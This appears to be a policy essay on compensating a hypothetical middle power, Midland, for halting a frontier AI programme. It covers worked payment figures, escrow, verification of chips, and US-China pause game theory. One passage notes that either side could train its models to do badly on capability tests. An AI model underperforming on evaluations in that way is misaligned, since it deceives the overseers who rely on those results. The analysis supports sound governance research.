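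The leading states may not want to share AI resources. Dennis and colleagues point out that export controls already limit the spread of these resources. In November 2026 Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ. Building data centres in poorer countries is one of the more obvious ways to share computing power without handing over the chips, so such a policy would leave American negotiators with less to offer.

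Chip controls might let the leaders in frontier AI do without benefit sharing, since they would have little reason to compensate a state for promising not to train a frontier model if it could not buy enough chips to do so. This argument is fairly strong for states with no chip industry but much weaker for China. Trump said in November that if the United States did not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". Bessent thinks Chinese chip makers are probably many years behind, but he attributes China's small orders of the H200 to its efforts to build its own supply.

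Controls also need help from other countries. The November rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in data centres in third countries. The governments of those countries have less reason to cooperate if they lose business and get nothing in return. Controls on China's chips also do not limit what American companies build. China would have little reason to accept a permanent limit on its training while the United States was free to continue, so the United States would have to give up something as well.

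## A worked compensation package for an AI agreement

Suppose Midland, an invented middle power, has a programme to build frontier AI, and the members of an agreement want Midland to stop the programme. Every figure for Midland below is assumed and is in billions of dollars a year.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Benefit the programme would bring | 8 |
| Less the cost of running it | −5 |
| Compliance cost | 3 |
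| Less Midland's gain from lower AI risk | −1 |
| Net compliance loss | 2 |

Under the restoration rule, Midland gets 2. This assumes that it would lose its gain of 1 from lower risk if it stayed out. If the others would limit their own AI anyway, and Midland would still get 0.6 of that gain, it would need 2.6 to join.

### What a promise of access is worth

Suppose the others offer Midland access to AI services worth *V* a year, and Midland thinks they will honour the offer with probability *q*. The offer is then worth *q* × *V* to Midland, and it covers the loss when

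*V* = 2 ÷ *q*.

The access must be worth 2.5 at *q* = 0.8 and 4 at *q* = 0.5. A cautious government would want more, because at *q* = 0.5 it faces an even chance of getting nothing.

Escrow reduces the total that the payers must provide. If Midland receives 1 in cash from escrow at the start of each year, the access only has to cover the other 1, so at *q* = 0.5 it must be worth 2 instead of 4. The payers then provide 3 in total and save 1. At *q* = 0.8, escrow saves them only 0.25, so it saves more when the two sides trust each other less.

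*V* is the value of the access beyond what Midland could buy anyway, so a contract with a list price of 2.5 might be worth only 1 to Midland.

### When nobody knows what AI will be worth

The least reliable number in the example is the 8, the forecast of what the programme would have brought Midland. If the true figure is 9, Midland's net loss rises from 2 to 3, so a forecast error of one eighth changes the compensation by half. If it is 20, the loss is 14, and at *q* = 0.8 the access would have to be worth 17.5. Lower trust, by comparison, added only 1.5 to the compensation required.

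Negotiators could avoid choosing a forecast by paying Midland a share of future AI income. Suppose the programme's benefit would always have been 2% of what the payers earn from AI, so a benefit of 8 corresponds to an AI income of 400. The table compares a fixed sum with two kinds of share.

| Programme's benefit | Payers' AI income | Midland's net loss | Fixed sum | 0.5% of AI income | 2% of AI income above 300 |
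|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 300 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 400 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 600 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 14 | 2 | 5 | 14 |

A simple share still leaves Midland 9 short when AI turns out to be very valuable. The programme's cost stays at 5, so Midland's loss grows faster than the payers' income. A larger share that starts only above a threshold matches the loss exactly, but only because the example assumes a fixed link between Midland's loss and the payers' income. In reality, Midland's programme might have failed while everyone else's succeeded.

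The agreement also reduces AI income. If it keeps every state's systems modest, Midland will receive little, even if its own programme would have earned a lot without the agreement. But in that case the payers won't have pulled ahead of Midland either. An income share mainly protects Midland against the risk that it stops its programme while others get rich from theirs.

A share also has to be large enough to matter. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a US-led project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves would share 10% of the equity, half of it divided equally and half by population. If 190 countries qualified and Midland had 50 million people, Midland would get about 0.06% of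 the profits. The project would have to distribute roughly $3.5 trillion a year for Midland to receive its $2 billion. The proposal also gives these countries cheap access to AI and a promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty, which might be worth more to Midland than the equity.

### Who qualifies, and for what

The agreement should pay only for programmes that existed before a cut-off date, so that no government announces one in order to be paid for cancelling it. Auditors could check what Midland had spent and which chips it had installed by that date, and ignore its plans. This would underpay a state whose programme was growing fast, which is another reason to include an income share.

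Cash is the most flexible payment and the easiest to put in escrow. It can replace the programme's lost profits. Midland can also pass some of it to the company and engineers who have to stop work, since they might otherwise take their knowledge to a state outside the agreement. Hosted access, in which the AI runs on a foreign company's computers, leaves Midland dependent on the supplier. Computing power gives Midland more independence but also makes the programme easier to restart.

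The AI chips described in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) might eventually offer a compromise. They would have a built-in processor that could prove what the chips are doing or prevent certain uses. A supplier could then put a model on Midland's own chips in a way that stopped Midland from copying or altering it and the supplier from taking it back. If this raised *q* from 0.5 to 0.8, the access would have to be worth 2.5 instead of 4. But Aarne and Petrie think existing commercial designs are probably not secure enough, and rivals might have to design new ones together.

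### Firms or states

The governments that want Midland to stop are the obvious ones to pay, because their countries become safer. AI companies also gain, because they lose a competitor, and they can provide access to their services for less than it is worth to Midland. If services worth 2.5 to Midland cost a company 1 to run, a government could reimburse the company and spend 1.5 less than if it sent Midland the same value in cash.

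Leaving the whole deal to companies would be unwise, however. They could use it to buy out the competitor they feared most, and when computing power was scarce they would prefer customers who paid full price. It might be better to fund the income share with a levy on AI revenue and have governments promise cash if a company fails to deliver. Revenue is a safer basis than profit because companies can move profit between countries or reduce it on paper.

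### Ending and revising the deal

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) recommends an initial term of five years. During this term, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering the dangers of rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse. A member could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

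The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. Finke wants members to have time to respond if an outsider starts building one. That period suits a state whose own data centres are still running, but Midland has dismissed its engineers and might need two years to rebuild. The payers could therefore keep two years' compensation, or 4, in escrow and release it to Midland if they ended the deal early.

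The payments should also shrink as the limits are relaxed. Once Midland is allowed to train the models it had planned, it gives up little, although it may still need help restarting. Generous compensation would give Midland a reason to keep the limits in place, so it should not have a decisive vote on relaxing them. Finke warns that a condition for relaxing the limits such as "no serious AI incidents" could tempt someone who wants to keep them to cause an incident.

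None of the treaties Finke surveys states what would have to be achieved for the whole treaty to end. An AI agreement could end on a fixed date, which is easy to verify but unrelated to whether AI has become safer, or after enough progress in safety research, which is more relevant but much harder to judge. Midland could accept either condition if the agreement linked its payments to the limits actually in force. The parties could review and update the AI income figures every two years without renegotiating the formula.

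### Checking that Midland has stopped

Inspectors can look for large collections of chips more easily than for ideas. Scher and colleagues suggest finding these chips by combining supply-chain records, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys the technical options but leaves out consumer chips, along with legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Those problems matter here because Midland may not want foreign inspectors in its data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) looks at how to check compliance with limits on research, and acknowledges that publishing such methods could help evaders.

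Even chips designed for verification need checking. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if inspectors tested one finished chip in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch with 1,000 compromised chips. A government could also claim some chips were lost in transit and use them secretly. Chips that need a regularly renewed licence would make this harder, because the other governments could refuse to renew the licences of the missing chips.

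Stopping the yearly payment may not be enough to deter cheating. Suppose a secret programme would still bring Midland 3 a year, inspectors would catch it 60% of the time, and they would wrongly accuse an honest Midland 5% of the time. If a finding of cheating cost Midland only its payment of 2, cheating would raise its expected penalty by 1.1, less than the 3 it would gain. A penalty of 6, equal to three years' payments, would raise it by 3.3, more than the gain. But an honest Midland would then expect to lose 0.3 a year to false accusations, and would want that added to its compensation.

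### Two rivals at the frontier

Payments work much less well between the United States and China. If the leader gives up its lead, no payment from the follower can restore it. But the lead may be worth less than it seems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home, and that China might start a preventive war before the United States achieved it.

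Aarne and Petrie offer a simple test of whether a rival would keep an agreement. They assign a value of 1 to the present balance of power and 0 to either losing the race or a catastrophe. If winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the expected value of racing is 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 times a state's chance of winning. This exceeds the agreement's value of 1 only if that chance is above 74%.

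A leader that put its chances of winning at 80% would expect 1.08 from racing, so the follower would have to offer concessions worth another 0.08, perhaps on trade. If winning were worth 2, the follower would have to offer another 0.44, which is probably more than any follower could. Aarne and Petrie admit that treating defeat as equal to catastrophe is unrealistic. Most governments would rather lose to a rival than be destroyed by AI, which makes racing more attractive than in this calculation.

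**Matched limits.** The two rivals could accept the same ceiling on training. This is easy to explain and looks fair, but if the leader has 100 units of computing power and the follower has 50, a ceiling of 50 would stop the leader from using half of its computing power for training and wouldn't restrict the follower at all.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models how long a joint pause could last. The follower starts six months behind, but it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because much of its progress comes from learning what the leader has already done. The leader would also have those 12 months to respond if the follower cheated during a joint pause. But both countries keep adding computers, so after two years the follower could catch up in less than six months by cheating. Deterring it then takes more monitoring, and eventually the burden of monitoring outweighs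 the benefit of the pause for one of the countries.

| Gan's scenario | How long voluntary cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| Main case | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |

These figures come from an illustrative scenario, but all fall well short of Finke's five-year term. Gan explains that the time runs out because computing power keeps growing. Limiting the total number of chips, as well as training, should therefore make a pause last longer.

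**A preserved ratio.** The rivals could instead both cut back by a fifth, leaving the leader with 80 units and the follower with 40. The leader would keep its two-to-one advantage, which makes this option easier for Washington to accept and harder for Beijing. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Japanese nationalists resented the ratio, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving.

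Former US national security adviser Jake Sullivan says Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). At talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials turned the conversation to export controls. But later that year, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, a rule that applies equally to both and put neither at a disadvantage.

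A ratio of chips could at least be checked by counting them, but a ratio of capability would depend on tests that either side could train its models to do badly on. Better algorithms could also change the balance of capability without any new chips.

**A joint project.** If both rivals owned the most capable systems together, neither would need compensation for the other's lead. Forethought's project does not offer this, partly because it is meant to be acceptable to the US government. The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other founding members 15%. China could join later and buy some of the 23% of equity set aside for other investors. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders, so China could not block one even if it bought the entire 23%.

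Each founder would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres, which would protect the founders, but not China, if the United States tried to take over. Forethought calls the plan work in progress, and it aims to build superintelligence under control rather than to stop its development. A project that gave the United States and China equal votes would treat China better, but VOA reports that experts do not expect the current talks to cover technological cooperation.

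### Would a frightened state stop for nothing?

A state would not need compensation for stopping if stopping were already in its interest. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that stopping can be in a state's interest, because a state that loses control of superintelligence endangers itself as well as its rival. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on their paper, contrasts superintelligence with ordinary weapons, which mainly threaten the other side.

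In their model, each of two states either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its AI safe. Suppose the states are equally capable and the loser gets nothing. If the rival pauses, a state does better to pause too once the harm from losing control is at least 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. If the rival races, the harm has to reach about 8.9 times that value. Between these figures, each state would be willing to pause if it knew the other had, so they need verification more than money.

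The result changes when one state is ahead. The table applies the paper's formulas to a leader with a 73% chance of winning when both make the same choice. A safe victory is worth 100 and losing control is worth −200. Each cell gives the leader's result, then the follower's.

| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 73, 27 | 19, 34 |
| Leader races | 51, −20 | 32, −7 |

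Both states do better if both pause than if both race. But if the leader pauses, the follower gets 34 by racing and only 27 by pausing. The leader expects the follower to race, so both race. If the leader paid the follower 8 for a verified pause, the follower would have 35 and the leader 65, and neither would want to race. The payment removes the follower's incentive to overtake a leader that has paused. It does not compensate the follower for a loss, because the follower loses nothing by pausing compared with both racing.

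If the loss from losing control were 300 instead, the follower would pause without payment as long as the leader also paused. The self-interest argument can therefore work, but only if governments are frightened enough. Roussel and colleagues point to expert warnings, polls and new safety institutes as signs that the perceived danger is rising. The essay concedes that current investment suggests the major powers still expect to gain more than they risk. The paper is a preprint, and the states in its model choose only once, whereas real governments can stop, watch each other and start again.

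The argument is weaker for Midland. If it valued the lower risk at 3 instead of 1, its net loss would be zero and it would appear to need no payment. But a middle power may contribute little to the danger, in which case most of that 3 comes from what the United States and China do, whether or not Midland joins. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to become harder to sustain with more than two players. Midland would also have a reason to understate how much it values the lower risk.

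### Signs that a package is failing

Signs of trouble would probably appear in Midland's spending before inspectors found a secret training run. If Midland keeps its research team together and goes on buying chips, it may be preparing to restart. It might have good reason to restart if the payers deliver its promised 2.5 of access only half the time. It would then be getting 1.25 on average, and its government would notice the 0.75 shortfall.

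Other signs would appear outside Midland. New programmes announced just before a review would suggest that the cut-off date is no longer credible. If AI income jumped from 400 to 1,000, a fixed payment of 2 would be hard to defend in Midland's parliament, even if the payers had kept every promise. The payers may stop refilling the escrow account as the five-year term runs out, and either of the two leaders may start refusing inspections while it adds computers. By then a follower could need only a few months to catch up.
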